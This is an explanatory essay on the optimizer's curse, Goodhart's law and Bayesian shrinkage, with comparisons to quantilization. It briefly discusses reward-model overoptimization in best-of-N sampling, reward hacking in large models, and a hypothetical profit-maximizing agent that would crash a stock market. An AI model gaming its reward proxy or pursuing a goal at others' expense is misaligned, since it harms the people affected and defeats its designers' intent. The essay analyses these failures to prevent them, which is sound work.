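# The Optimizer's Curse and Bayesian Shrinkage as an Alternative to Quantilization

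## Choosing by an imperfect estimate

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the option with the highest estimated value to be worth less than its estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it occurs even when the estimates are right on average. The effect arises because some estimates are too high and others too low, and choosing the highest favors those that are too high.

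Decision analysts have proposed that an agent work out how far its estimates are likely to be off, correct them, and take the best option by the corrected figures. AI safety researchers have proposed quantilization, in which the agent draws at random from the better part of a range of options it has reason to trust, instead of taking the best-looking option. The two methods require different kinds of knowledge, and comparing them takes a few terms from probability and decision theory.

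### The proxy and the true value

In this literature, an agent is anything that picks one action from a set, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Each action *a* has a true value V(*a*), its worth by the standard that the agent's employers or designers want it to serve. The agent cannot observe V, so it uses a proxy U(*a*), an estimate or score that it can compute for every action. The error is X(*a*) = U(*a*) − V(*a*), which is positive when the proxy overestimates the true value.

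Suppose a manager ranks twenty proposed projects by forecast profit and funds the top one. The forecast is U. The true value, V, is usually defined as the project's expected profit, the average of the possible profits weighted by their probabilities, as calculated by an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power. This is Smith and Winkler's definition, which Ben-Haim (2019) reprints in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The real analysis may have been a $50,000 consulting job. The profit the project finally earns also depends on luck, so a sound project can still lose money. The error X measures only the error in the forecast and excludes the effect of luck.

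*The Optimizer's and Winner's Curses*, an INFORMS conference talk on project selection, describes companies that persistently overvalue their portfolios of new products and whose executives blame optimistic evaluators. The optimizer's curse would produce the same pattern even if the evaluators were unbiased.

A second example is best-of-N sampling, which developers often use with language models. They have the model write N answers to the same question, then use a reward model, a separate model trained to score answers, to pick the one to show. The score is U, and the answer's real quality is V. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested this with a small language model on grade-school mathematics problems and checked the top-scoring answers against the known solutions. As N grew, accuracy rose to a peak of 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On a set of harder and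 more varied reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

The experimenters could see this because a mathematics problem has a checkable answer. Developers usually cannot observe the objective they care about. They build the proxy from human annotations, labels by other AI systems or automatic tests, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes.

### Unbiased estimates, priors and posteriors

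An estimate is unbiased if its errors average out to zero for any given true value. Being unbiased is not enough to justify taking an estimate at face value, as the following made-up example shows.

Suppose the manager's firm has looked at 100 projects. Eighty were ordinary, with a true value of $2 million each, and twenty were good, with a true value of $6 million each. The forecasts were exactly right half the time, $4 million too high a quarter of the time, and $4 million too low the rest of the time.

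| | Forecast −2 | Forecast 2 | Forecast 6 | Forecast 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary projects (V = 2) | 20 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Good projects (V = 6) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Average true value | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 6.0 |

The forecasts in each row are unbiased, averaging $2 million for the ordinary projects and $6 million for the good ones. But the manager knows only a project's forecast, not which row it belongs to, so she has to read down a column. Of the thirty projects with a forecast of $6 million, twenty were ordinary projects that the analysts had overrated. The thirty had an average true value of about $3.3 million, so she should expect that much from a project with a $6 million forecast, even though the forecasts in each row are unbiased.

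The prior is the set of probabilities the manager holds before she sees the forecast, here 80% for an ordinary project and 20% for a good one. The posterior is the set of probabilities she holds after seeing it. For a forecast of 6, the posterior is two thirds for ordinary and one third for good. The posterior mean is the expected true value under those probabilities, the 3.3 in the table. Bayes' rule calculates the posterior from the prior and the chances of each forecast given each true value. The prior and these chances together make up an error model.

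In this example, the firm's records supplied both, and the manager only had to count. Much of the disagreement about the optimizer's curse concerns agents that have no such records, or have records only of the kinds of action they have already tried.

### Deterministic and randomized choice

A choice is deterministic if the same scores always lead to the same action, and randomized if the agent draws its action from a probability distribution. Best-of-N sampling is deterministic once the N answers have been generated, because it picks the one with the highest score. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare it with a randomized version, soft best-of-*n*, which draws an answer from the pool with probability proportional to e<sup>λU</sup>, where U is the answer's score and λ sets how much the score counts. At λ = 0 every answer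 in the pool is equally likely, and as λ grows the draw gets closer to always taking the top scorer.

A randomized choice has an expected value too: the average of the expected values of the actions it might produce, weighted by their chances. An average cannot exceed its largest member. So an agent that knew which action had the highest expected true value would gain nothing by drawing lots, and a case for randomizing has to start from something the agent doesn't know, or has got wrong. (In games against an opponent who tries to predict the agent's move, unpredictability can be worth something in itself.)

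### Goodhart's law

The optimizer's curse is one of several problems with using proxies. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a pattern found in past statistics is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) reports that Keith Hoskin reworded the remark in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern popularized it a year later. It is now usually stated as when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

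Goodhart's law covers several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) classify them by mechanism in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, and their terms have become standard in AI safety.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high proxy also selects for the noise in the proxy. In the simplest model, the proxy U is the true value V plus random noise, so an action with a very high U probably has both a high V and positive noise. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this form as unavoidable because it follows from any inexact measure. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, equate it with the optimizer's curse and give the example of a basketball coach who drafts players by height alone. Height correlates with ability, so the coach gets a better team than he would by choosing at random, but not as good a team as the general trend between height and ability would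 lead him to expect.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when extreme values of the proxy lie in a region where the usual relation between U and V no longer holds. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Readings from ordinary days would show a steady relation between measured wind and damage, but one could not predict from them what happens in a storm. The fall in accuracy in the best-of-N experiment looks like extremal Goodhart. Yu and colleagues explain that a larger pool contains more answers unlike those the reward model learned from, and some of these score well for spurious reasons. The simplest kind of noise would have made the winning scores too high without making the winning answers worse.

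Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone with different goals exploits the proxy. If department heads know that the manager funds the highest forecast, they have a reason to inflate their forecasts, so the errors are no longer accidental. The standard example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. Adversarial Goodhart can also occur without a second person. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a large and rich enough space of options is bound to contain some that work as adversarial strategies, and that a hard enough search will find them.

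Manheim and Garrabrant also describe causal Goodhart, in which acting on the proxy breaks its link with the goal. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain. This form matters most to an agent that can intervene on the proxy. When the agent only picks among finished options, causal Goodhart can be hard to distinguish from the regressional form. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a hypothetical reward model that has learned to favor long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting by that score produces longer answers that are no better, and in the paper's experiments the effect would look much like noise.

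### Correcting the estimate, or limiting the search

Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", is to write down an error model, use Bayes' rule to compute the posterior mean of every action, and choose the action with the highest one. An agent that follows this rule is a Bayesian maximizer. Its choice is still deterministic, but the figure it maximizes already allows for error. The adjustment lowers high estimates, the least reliable ones most, so a modest but reliable forecast can rank above a higher but less reliable one. The statistician Andrew Gelman recalls in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that he published a paper with much the same hierarchical Bayesian analysis a year after Smith and Winkler, and that it received almost no attention. Ben-Haim, who prefers methods that do without probabilities, objects to the remedy in his lecture notes by asking where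 the probability distributions come from.

Quantilization leaves the estimates unchanged and limits how hard the agent optimizes them. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. The designer supplies a base distribution γ over actions, such as the actions a careful person might take, weighted by their likelihood. A *q*-quantilizer ranks these actions by U and draws one at random from the top fraction *q*, or the top 1% when *q* = 0.01. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that is told to make money on the stock market and whose utility function ignores whether it causes a crash. A maximizer would cause a crash if that made the most money. Few ordinary traders cause crashes, so a quantilizer based on their behavior is unlikely to cause one, and Taylor's guarantee limits the expected harm to 1/*q* times that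 of the base distribution. The designer doesn't have to identify the dangerous actions but does have to be right that γ is safe on average, and the agent gives up whatever it could have gained from the very best actions.

Smith and Winkler's remedy may seem to make the random draw unnecessary. If the posterior means already account for the risk of a crash, the dangerous trades have been marked down by the right amount, and choosing at random among the better actions can only lower the average. The *AISC team report* (2023), by a group at the research program AI Safety Camp, concludes that an agent with well-calibrated beliefs about the true value always does best by maximizing expected value. The group doubts that a real agent could have such beliefs, so it turned to randomized methods.

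In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant called the regressional form of Goodhart's law the easiest to beat ("just use Bayes!"), but warned that the calculation is often intractable and that its result can be trusted only if the truth is among the hypotheses the agent considers. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Demski withdrew the claim that Bayes' rule fully beats even this form, and argued that a good account of Goodhart's law should cover the problems quantilization solves. If he is right, quantilization solves some problems that Bayesian correction does not, so an agent that can correct its estimates and maximize may still have a reason to quantilize.

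## Why the highest estimate disappoints

The optimizer's curse has a short proof, which also makes clear when the average overestimate is zero.

### The proof

Fix the true values of all the actions and suppose that each estimate is unbiased. Let *b* be the action with the highest true value, and let *s* be the action the agent selects, the one with the highest estimate. The agent doesn't know which action is *b*, and *s* depends on how the errors happen to fall. However they fall,

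U(*s*) − V(*s*) ≥ U(*s*) − V(*b*) ≥ U(*b*) − V(*b*).

The left inequality holds because no action is worth more than *b*, and the right one because no action has a higher estimate than *s*. U(*b*) − V(*b*) is the error for one fixed action, so it averages zero over all possible errors. The error for the selected action, U(*s*) − V(*s*), must therefore average zero or more. This is Smith and Winkler's theorem, and Ben-Haim gives the proof in this form.

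The average overestimate is positive rather than zero if the errors have any chance of lifting another action's estimate above *b*'s. The errors need not be normal, independent or equally large. They average to zero for an action fixed in advance, but not for *s*, because the agent chose *s* for its high estimate.

### The size of the overestimate

Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three actions, each with a true value of 0. The estimates have independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is below zero only when all three are, which happens one time in eight. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the agent should expect to be disappointed by 0.85 standard deviations. If the actions were projects worth $2 million each, and the forecasts had a standard deviation of $1 million, the highest forecast would average $2.85 million.

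The overestimate grows with the number of actions:

| Number of actions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate (standard deviations) | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.54 | about 2 |

The figures up to ten are Smith and Winkler's. The figure for thirty comes from Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, as quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. For larger numbers, Yu and colleagues use a standard bound in their analysis of best-of-N sampling. With *N* actions, the average is at most √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations, and it approaches this bound as *N* grows. The bound is 3.7 for a thousand actions and 5.3 for a million. So if the noise is normal, the overestimate grows only slowly as the search widens.

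In these examples the actions are all equally good, so a high estimate is pure luck. If the true values differ, a high estimate partly reflects a higher true value. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for this case. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, *m* the figure from the table, and λ the reliability of the estimates, meaning the share of their variance that comes from real differences in value. If values and noise are both normal, the average overestimate is σ*m*√(1 − λ). When λ = 0, this is σ*m*, as in the table. When λ = 0.8, the overestimate is a little under half as large.

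*The best cause will disappoint you*, by the blogger titotal, describes a simulation that can be used to check the formula. The number of lives saved per million dollars varies across thirty imaginary charities with a standard deviation of 100, and an evaluator estimates each charity's number with an error of standard deviation 50. The reliability is then 0.8, and the formula predicts an overestimate of about 46 lives for the top-ranked charity. Over ten thousand runs, the median overestimate was about 50 lives, roughly 25% of the number the charity actually saved.

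The overestimate is smaller when the estimates share errors. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good actions whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount, say $1 million. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the agent picks a high one whenever it can. Its chosen estimate is then $500,000 too high on average. If the two errors always go in the same direction, the chosen estimate is too high as often as it is too low, so the average overestimate is zero. If they always go in opposite directions, one estimate is always $1 million too high and the agent always picks it. In practice, estimates often share some error. Several plans for the same research project, for example, may all rely on one guess about whether the technology will work.

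### The winner's curse and the history of the idea

The earliest well-known version of the idea comes from auctions. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, examined why the industry had earned so little from its drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico. Suppose several companies bid for a tract worth the same to all of them, each relying on an unbiased estimate from its own experts. The company with the highest estimate will tend to win, and its estimate is probably too high, a problem known as the winner's curse. Thaler's *The Winner's Curse* (1988) distinguishes a severe form, in which the winner pays more than the tract is worth, from a mild one, in which it may still profit, but less than it expected.

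Thaler describes an experiment in which Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to business students. Each jar was worth $8. The students' guesses averaged only $5.13, but over 48 auctions the winning bids averaged $10.01. The winners overpaid even though the average guess was too low, because the winning bid came from the top of the range. The evidence from oil leases is less clear. One analysis of 1,223 leases in the Gulf found an average loss of $192,128 per lease. Another, using different assumptions about interest rates and oil prices, found that the companies had made money, although 12 of the 18 main bidders would have made more by bidding less.

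The optimizer's curse has the same mathematics as the winner's curse, but in an auction many evaluators judge one item, while an optimizer judges many items itself. A bidder sees only its own estimate and has to infer from winning that its rivals' estimates were probably lower, whereas an optimizer sees all the estimates and has no rivals. A bidder can protect itself by bidding less than its estimate, and Thaler notes that the curse would not occur if all the bidders were rational. The tract is the same whoever wins it, so the winner's error affects only who gets it and at what price, while an optimizer's errors can lead it to choose a worse action.

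Several authors noticed the effect outside auctions before it had its present name. In 1974 K. C. Brown published a note on why companies' forecasts of investment projects look too optimistic in hindsight. Companies don't adopt the projects with low forecasts, so high forecasts are overrepresented among those they can later compare with results. In 1984 Harrison and March used the term "postdecision surprise" for the gap between what a decision yields and what the decision maker expected. Smith and Winkler cite both works in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

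Rogard, Gelman and Lu circulated a draft of *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees* in 2005, the year before Smith and Winkler published. They considered an agent that will face one of many possible situations and must choose between two options in each. If the agent plans to take the option with the higher estimate every time, and averages those estimates to value the whole plan, the result is too high. Smith and Winkler instead studied a single choice among many options. Gelman regards the two problems as cases of one principle, and regrets that the two groups worked independently, since each paper had material that the other lacked.

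### A forecast that is too high and a choice that is wrong

In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman points out that the curse, in his setting, is that the agent expects too much from its choice, even though it chooses as well as it can. In other settings the agent also chooses badly, and discussions of the curse often fail to distinguish the two harms.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate them. They study companies that try out different versions of a product or message on random groups of people and adopt the version with the best results. In the notation of the proof, they split the overestimate as

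U(*s*) − V(*s*) = [U(*s*) − V(*b*)] + [V(*b*) − V(*s*)].

The regret, V(*b*) − V(*s*), is the value the agent loses by not choosing the best action. The other term is the amount by which the winning estimate exceeds the value of the best action. When three actions are all worth 0, every choice is equally good, so the regret is zero and the whole 0.85 is a false expectation.

Smith and Winkler also considered three actions that are not equally good, with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ and the same noise as before. The table they printed in 2006 contained a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, put right after a consultant named Tim Nieman pointed it out. At Δ = 1 the average overestimate is 0.54, and not 0.22 as first printed. Ben-Haim's lecture notes still reproduce the old table. The old figures match the average of U(*s*) − V(*b*), which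 means that they left out the regret. Subtracting them from the corrected figures therefore gives the regret:

| Separation Δ | Average overestimate (corrected) | Part of it that is regret | Chance of choosing the action worth Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 66% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 92% |

The overestimate falls steadily as the gap between the actions' true values grows, but the regret first rises and then falls. Choosing a worse action loses little value when the actions are nearly equal, and it rarely happens when their values are far apart.

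Even where the regret is largest, the agent in this example can do no better than to take the highest estimate, because the three estimates are equally reliable and it knows nothing else about the actions. Correcting the estimates would improve its forecast without changing its choice. Berman and colleagues found much the same in simulations of experiments with two versions and equal noise. When the versions were similar, cross-fitting, which uses separate parts of the data to choose the winner and to estimate its value, gave the least biased forecast of the winner's value. But the uncorrected averages were best for choosing the winner. In titotal's simulation, the top-ranked charity was the best one a little more than half the time, and when it wasn't, it was usually among the best three.

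An inflated forecast can still lead to a bad decision if the agent compares it with something outside the ranking. For example, a company with a well-tested product may have to decide whether the winning alternative is enough of an improvement to justify the cost of switching. The company knows the value of its existing product well but overestimates the winner's, so the comparison is biased toward switching.

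Noise can also push bad actions to the top of the ranking. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the noise in the agent's estimates of them has a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and the noise has a standard deviation of $100. All ten estimates are unbiased. By the earlier figures for five actions, the highest estimate averages about $12 among the good actions and about $96 among the bad ones. The top estimate belongs to a bad action about nine times in ten. On average, an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate expects to gain about $99 but loses about $17. Picking one of the ten at random would lose only $5 on average.

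Picking the top-scoring answer from a language model can disappoint in a similar way. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats the choice as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring incorrect ones. If scores are normally distributed and those of incorrect answers vary widely enough, a larger pool can make the chosen answer more likely to be wrong, even if correct answers score higher on average. This is because the highest scores in a large pool come mostly from the group with the wider spread.

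In Yudkowsky's example the noisy actions are also the bad ones, but unequal noise does damage even when the noisy options are as good on average as the rest. In a second simulation, titotal made fifteen of the thirty charities "speculative". They were as good on average as the other fifteen, but the errors in their estimates were four times as large. The top-ranked charity was speculative 93% of the time, and about 70% of the time the evaluator picked the wrong type of charity. Ignoring the speculative charities and funding the highest-ranked of the rest saved nearly twice as many lives as following the full ranking. But the evaluator could do this only because it knew which estimates were unreliable, and ranking by U alone leaves that information out.

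## Correcting the estimate with Bayes' rule

In titotal's second simulation, the evaluator did better by ignoring the speculative charities, whose estimates were unreliable. But a speculative charity with a high enough estimate might still deserve the money. Instead of excluding these charities, the evaluator can use Bayes' rule to discount every estimate, with larger discounts for noisier ones.

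### The shrinkage formula

The calculation is simplest when both the true values and the noise are normal. Suppose the true values of a certain kind of action have mean *m* and standard deviation τ. This is the prior. Each proxy U is the true value V plus independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a true value V is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of getting the score U if V is correct:

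e<sup>−(V − m)²/2τ²</sup> × e<sup>−(U − V)²/2σ²</sup>

The two exponents add up to a quadratic in V, so the posterior is also normal, and its mean lies at its peak. Setting the derivative to zero gives (V − *m*)/τ² = (U − V)/σ², and solving for V gives the posterior mean:

E[V | U] = *m* + λ(U − *m*), where λ = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The fraction λ is the reliability of the estimate, as in Arbuzov's formula. The correction moves the score toward the prior mean, leaving λ times the original distance between them.

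Suppose the manager's projects are worth $2 million on average, with a standard deviation of $1 million, and her forecasts have noise with a standard deviation of $2 million. The reliability is 1/(1 + 4), or one fifth. A project with a forecast of $7 million is $5 million above average on paper, and she should expect it to be $1 million above average, so her corrected forecast is $3 million. With a noise of only $500,000 the reliability would be 0.8 and the corrected forecast $6 million. (The correction is a straight line only because everything here is normal. With other distributions it can bend, and for some kinds of noise a higher score can even lower the posterior mean.)

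As the table of 100 projects showed, forecasts can be right on average among projects with the same true value but wrong on average among projects with the same forecast. Senn (2008) compares overlooking this difference to concluding that Europeans are Greek because Greeks are European.

### Why the expected disappointment is zero

Let V̂(*a*) be the posterior mean of action *a* given the scores of all the actions, and let *s* now be the action with the highest posterior mean. The agent expects V̂(*s*) and gets V(*s*). To find the average gap, hold the scores fixed and average over the true values that might lie behind them. With the scores fixed, the agent always picks the same action and always forecasts the same number. The average true value of that action, given those scores, is V̂(*s*) by definition. The average gap is therefore zero for every possible set of scores, and so it is zero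 overall:

E[V̂(*s*) − V(*s*)] = E[V̂(*s*) − E[V(*s*) | all scores]] = E[V̂(*s*) − V̂(*s*)] = 0.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives the proof in these steps. The proof requires the agent's error model to be right, meaning that the true values and errors occur with the probabilities in the model. It doesn't require normal distributions, independent errors or equal noise. It also doesn't require *s* to have the highest posterior mean, because the argument works for any rule that chooses using only the scores.

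One commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the adjustment only produces new estimates, leaving the agent with the same problem. The proof rules this out if the error model is right, because the posterior mean already accounts for the likely error in each score, so picking the option with the highest posterior mean introduces no new bias.

Three actions are enough to check the result. Let their true values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the noise also have a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of three averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, as Smith and Winkler found, so the top score averages 0.85 × 1.41 = 1.20. The reliability is one half, so the winner's true value averages 0.60. An agent that believes the raw score is therefore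 disappointed by 0.60 on average, and halving the score removes this bias.

Both agents choose the same action. An agent that could see the true values would do better, averaging 0.85. The correction removes the false expectation but not the regret of 0.25, because no calculation can recover information missing from the scores.

The guarantee is also an average over the prior, and it can fail for particular true values. Suppose all three actions are worth exactly 0, as in Smith and Winkler's example, and the agent still uses the prior with a standard deviation of 1. The top score averages 0.85 and the corrected forecast averages 0.42, so the agent is still disappointed on average. Cases where one action is much better than the rest offset this disappointment. That action's score usually wins with little help from luck, so halving it gives a forecast that is too low.

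The Bayesian maximizer also chooses at least as well, on average, as an agent that follows the raw scores. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* adds a short proof, which Smith and Winkler did not spell out. Let *j* be the action with the highest raw score. Given any set of scores, the expected true value of *s* is V̂(*s*) and that of *j* is V̂(*j*). V̂(*s*) is at least as large because *s* has the highest posterior mean. Averaging over all sets of scores preserves the inequality. The same argument covers every other way of choosing from the scores, including choosing at random. The Bayesian maximizer does strictly better than the agent that follows raw scores if they sometimes choose actions with different posterior means.

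### When the correction changes the choice

If all the actions have the same prior and equally noisy, independent scores, the formula applies the same *m* and λ to each. A higher score then always gives a higher posterior mean, so the correction doesn't change the ranking. A company that ranks similar projects by similar analyses can expect the correction to improve its budgets, but not to change which projects it chooses.

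Unequal noise can reverse the ranking. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and consider two actions:

| | Score | Noise (standard deviation) | Reliability | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful estimate | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Rough estimate | 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The rough estimate would have to exceed 8 for its action to rank first. Under this error model, an estimate that high occurs about once in 6,000 actions.

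The correction also handles Yudkowsky's ten actions, five worth $10 with a noise of $2 and five worth −$20 with a noise of $100. Suppose the agent knows how noisy each estimate is but doesn't know that the noisy ones belong to bad actions. It uses one normal prior for all ten, with their actual mean of −$5 and standard deviation of $15. The top score is typically $12 among the good actions and $96 among the bad ones, and the correction shrinks these to $11.70 and −$2.80. A bad action would need a score of about $750 to win. The normal prior is a poor description of values that are all either $10 or −$20, but it is good enough here because the noise levels are so different.

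The ranking can also change when the actions have different prior means. Suppose a firm's new ventures have been worth nothing on average, its extensions of existing products have been worth $2 million on average, and the reliability is one half for both. A venture with a forecast of $3 million shrinks to $1.5 million, while an extension with a forecast of $2 million stays at $2 million and ranks higher. The result depends on which group the firm puts a project in, and a project that sells an existing product in a new market could belong to either.

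When several estimates share an error, the posterior mean of one action depends on the scores of the others. Suppose two plans each score 2 and rely on the same guess about demand, so their errors are identical, while a third plan scores 1.9 and has an independent error. The plans' true values and the errors all have prior mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Correcting each score separately gives posterior means of 1.0 for the first two plans and 0.95 for the third. But two high scores based on the same guess are evidence that the guess was too optimistic. Using both scores lowers the posterior means of the first two plans to 0.67, which makes the third plan the best choice.

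An error shared equally by all the actions doesn't change their ranking. Lu and Deng (2016), in *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*, worked out a case in which the errors have a common part and so do the true values. Each posterior mean is then a fixed fraction of the action's own score plus a term that is the same for every action. High scores for other actions lower an action's posterior mean if the errors have more in common than the true values do, and raise it if they have less.

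### Learning the prior from the estimates

The formula requires a prior mean and a prior standard deviation, and an agent may not have either. If it has estimated many similar actions, it can work them out from those estimates.

A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example. Ten boxes of gold coins are each marked with an estimate of how many coins they hold. One estimate is 50 and has almost no error. The other nine are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, and the error in each is the difference between the rolls of two twenty-sided dice. Someone who chooses the highest estimate takes the box marked 60.

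The nine numbers average 48.6 and have a variance of about 72. The dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5, which leaves about 5 for real differences between the boxes. The reliability is therefore about 5/72, or 0.07. The estimate for the box marked 60 shrinks to 49.4, so the box marked 50 is the better choice. The commenter had actually put 45 coins in each of the nine boxes.

This method, called empirical Bayes, estimates the prior from the scores and then treats that estimate as known. With only nine boxes the estimate is rough, and a slightly different set of rolls could have given a reliability of zero or 0.3. A hierarchical model instead gives *m* and τ their own priors, so the agent's posterior means account for its uncertainty about them.

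Smith and Winkler proposed a hierarchical prior. As *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes it, each estimate shrinks toward a weighted average of the agent's prior mean and the mean of its estimates. The mean of the estimates gets more weight as their number grows. A formula in Senn (2008), *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*, indicates roughly how fast. In the simplest case, all the actions in a class have the same unknown value, and the noise has half the variance of the prior for that value. The mean of the estimates then gets a weight of 0.67 with one estimate, 0.89 with four and 0.995 with 99.

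Technology companies get many such estimates from randomized tests of product changes. When they add up the measured effects of the changes they launched, the total is too high because of the winner's curse. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) tested a correction at Meta. Using 167 experiments that Meta had later repeated with new participants, they compared how well three methods predicted the second result from the first.

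The unadjusted results missed the repeat results by 0.128 percentage points on average. Ordinary shrinkage, with one prior for all the experiments, missed by 0.112. The hybrid method, which lets the amount of shrinkage vary, missed by 0.101, or 21% less than with no correction. Some of the remaining error comes from noise in the repeat experiments, which no method could have predicted. The 90% intervals from all three methods contained the repeat result 91% or 92% of the time, so the improvement was in the point forecasts.

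Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) explain the hybrid method in a longer paper with the same title. They set the prior mean to zero, because most product changes have little effect, and estimate a common prior variance τ² from past experiments. For each new experiment they then replace τ² with (U² + τ²)/4, so that an experiment with an extreme result gets a wider prior. The table compares the two methods when τ and σ are both 1:

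| Score | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shrinkage | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| Hybrid shrinkage | 0.33 | 1.11 | 4.33 | 9.62 |

The hybrid method shrinks small effects more and large effects much less. It suits a company whose changes usually have no effect but occasionally have a large one. It would be a bad choice if the extreme scores came from extreme errors. It also departs from strict Bayesian reasoning by using the same score twice, once to set the prior and once to update it, so the zero-disappointment proof doesn't cover it.

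In simulations, Mudd and colleagues found that no method beat ordinary shrinkage when its prior was right. When the true effects had much heavier tails than the prior, ordinary shrinkage did worse than no correction because it shrank the estimates for the real successes too much. The hybrid method did better than no correction in both cases.

They also simulated a company that launches a change only if it does well on two measures, such as clicks and revenue, and then estimates its effect on revenue from the revenue data alone. The choice then depends on scores that the error model leaves out, which breaks a condition of the zero-disappointment proof. Ordinary shrinkage did worse as the true effects on the two measures became more closely correlated. It ignored the fact that a good result for clicks was evidence of a real effect on revenue, so it shrank the revenue estimates too much.

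### Whether the winner needs a further correction

Statisticians who avoid priors have to correct explicitly for having chosen the winner after seeing the results. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) derives estimates and confidence intervals that remain valid given which option won. Like the cross-fitting that Berman and colleagues tested, these methods can correct the forecast without a prior, but they don't give the agent a way to rank a rough estimate against a careful one.

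In 1994 the statistician Philip Dawid argued that a Bayesian needs no such correction. Posterior distributions are "already fully conditioned on the data," and the agent used the same data to choose the winner, so learning which option won adds no information. The argument is correct, but many statisticians find its consequences hard to accept. With a very wide prior, the posterior mean is almost the same as the winner's raw score, which everyone agrees is too high, yet Dawid's argument implies that a Bayesian should not correct it.

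Senn illustrated Dawid's claim with simulated drug trials. Each trial had ten drugs, whose true effects had a standard deviation of 1. The measurement noise had a standard deviation of 2, so the reliability was 0.2. In 500 trials he picked one of the ten drugs at random, and in another 500 he picked the one with the highest measurement. The slope of true effect against measured effect was 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the winners. A drug that measured 4 therefore had a true effect of about 0.8 on average, whether it was a random pick or a winner. Shrinkage tends to lower winners' estimates more, but only because their measurements tend to be higher.

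Senn (2013) explains in *Dawid's Selection Paradox* why the other nine drugs make no difference. An agent with a fully specified prior claims to know the whole distribution of true effects. This is like having already measured thousands of drugs with great precision, so nine noisy measurements add almost nothing. Most people who use such a prior for convenience know far less about the distribution than the prior implies.

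If the agent is less sure of the prior, the other scores matter too. Senn considered drugs from one chemical class, whose true effects vary around a class average that the agent doesn't know. Poor results for the other drugs then suggest that the class is weak and that the highest result was lucky. Lu and Deng calculated an example with ten drugs, a noise of 2 and half of the variance in true effects shared by the class. A drug that measured 3.25 would have an expected effect of 0.65 if the agent knew nothing else. If the agent also learns that this was the highest of the ten measurements, the expected effect falls to 0.40. Only an agent that hasn't seen the other nine measurements needs this adjustment for selection. Lu and Deng show that once the agent has taken all ten into account, knowing that this one was the highest makes no further difference.

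A Bayesian does need a correction when someone has withheld data. Senn gives the example of a researcher who measures one treatment 200 times, splits the measurements into ten batches of 20, and reports only the batch with the highest average. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008), by Daniel Yekutieli, builds on work by Mandel and Rinott to state the general rule. A Bayesian must adjust for the selection if there is a single true value and someone keeps testing it until a result passes, but not if each result that passes has its own true value, drawn afresh from the prior. An agent that scores each of its options once and looks at every score therefore needs no such adjustment. The manager would need one if a department head reran a forecast until it came out high and sent her only the last version.

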